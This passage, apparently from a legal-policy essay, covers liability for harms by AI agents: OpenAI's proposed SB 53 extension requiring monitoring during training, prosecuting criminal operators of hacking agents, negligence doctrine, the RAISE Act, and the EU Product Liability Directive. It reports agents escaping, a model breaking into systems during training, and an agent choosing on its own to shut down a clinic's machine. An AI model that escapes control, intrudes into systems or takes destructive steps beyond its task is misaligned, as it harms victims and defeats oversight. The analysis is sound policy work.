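*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a different remedy in late August. The company asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The extension would require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or opening confidential files, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development.

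This proposal would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because the duty to monitor would begin when training does, and regulators would not have to wait for 50 casualties or decide what anyone had foreseen. A duty to monitor would not have been enough without a duty to act on alarms, since OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert in June.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford the staff and technology to comply. He also accepted that the rules might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection would be weaker if the new duty applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but that would exempt small companies,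 whose agents can also escape.

### When the operator is a criminal

In the Hugging Face incident, the operator and the developer were the same company, which had a known address and enough money to pay a judgment. In the three malicious campaigns, the operator is the obvious person to prosecute and sue, but is hard to bring to court. Nobody has publicly named the Cairn hacker or the operator of exploit_agent. The espionage group probably had a state behind it, and foreign governments are usually immune from suits in American courts. The payroll thief would be easier to find, because the wages went to his account.

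Victims will therefore look for other defendants. In the payroll case, the firm that maintained the software is probably the most exposed to liability, because it had a contract with the robbed company and one of its own employees reused a password. The author of a free program such as Cairn or ARTEX may be anonymous or have no money. A developer like Anthropic is easy to find, but DeepSeek is in China, where an American judgment is difficult to enforce. If a hacker used models from both developers, the victim may be able to sue only the more careful one.

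If a victim sued the developer for negligence, the developer would probably argue that the thief's crime broke the chain of responsibility. American courts often accept this argument when someone else deliberately committed a crime, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 1970 a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline.

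Developers test their models for hacking because they expect criminals to try it, so the landlord's case helps victims of agents. A 2023 US Supreme Court decision helps developers. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group, which used their services to recruit and raise money. The court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that providing a service to everyone and failing to remove some bad users was too remote from the attack. A developer would cite this decision, although the claim was for aiding terrorism rather than for negligence.

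In cases between these two, responsibility depends largely on how specific the warning was. Plaintiffs are already testing this in lawsuits over chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who alleges that she reported a dangerous user and that OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. The user was later charged with felonies including assault with a deadly weapon. She is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

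Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly concealing ChatGPT's risks. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General calls the result a public nuisance and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians.

If liability in these cases depends on whether a developer had specific warnings, developers may have a reason not to monitor their customers' agents. Monitoring will produce warnings that a plaintiff can later use against a company that could otherwise have pleaded ignorance. A legal duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed for development, would remove this incentive if it also covered customers' agents.

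The first version of the RAISE Act would have held a developer responsible for harm done by another person, such as a criminal, only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. For the payroll theft, the last condition would be the easiest to argue with evidence, since investigators can rerun the attack on a model with stronger safeguards.

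The EU has adopted a rule that favours victims more. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires makers to pay for harm from a defect even if they were careful. The maker owes the victim just as much if a third party's act contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or damage to private property. The clinic therefore could not claim, but a patient injured by its closure might have a case if they could prove the model was defective.

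The clinic's closure also weakens the usual argument about intervening crimes. The thief's decision to steal the wages was free, deliberate and informed, as Hart and Honoré require, so the developer has a good argument that he alone is responsible for that loss. But he did not decide to shut down the machine and did not know that the clinic used it. The agent chose that step, and its disposition to do so came from the developer's training. A court could therefore hold the developer partly responsible for the closure but not for the theft. The clinic would need the agent's log to prove that the agent, not the thief, chose the step. If the thief ran a downloaded model, the only copy of the log may be on his server.
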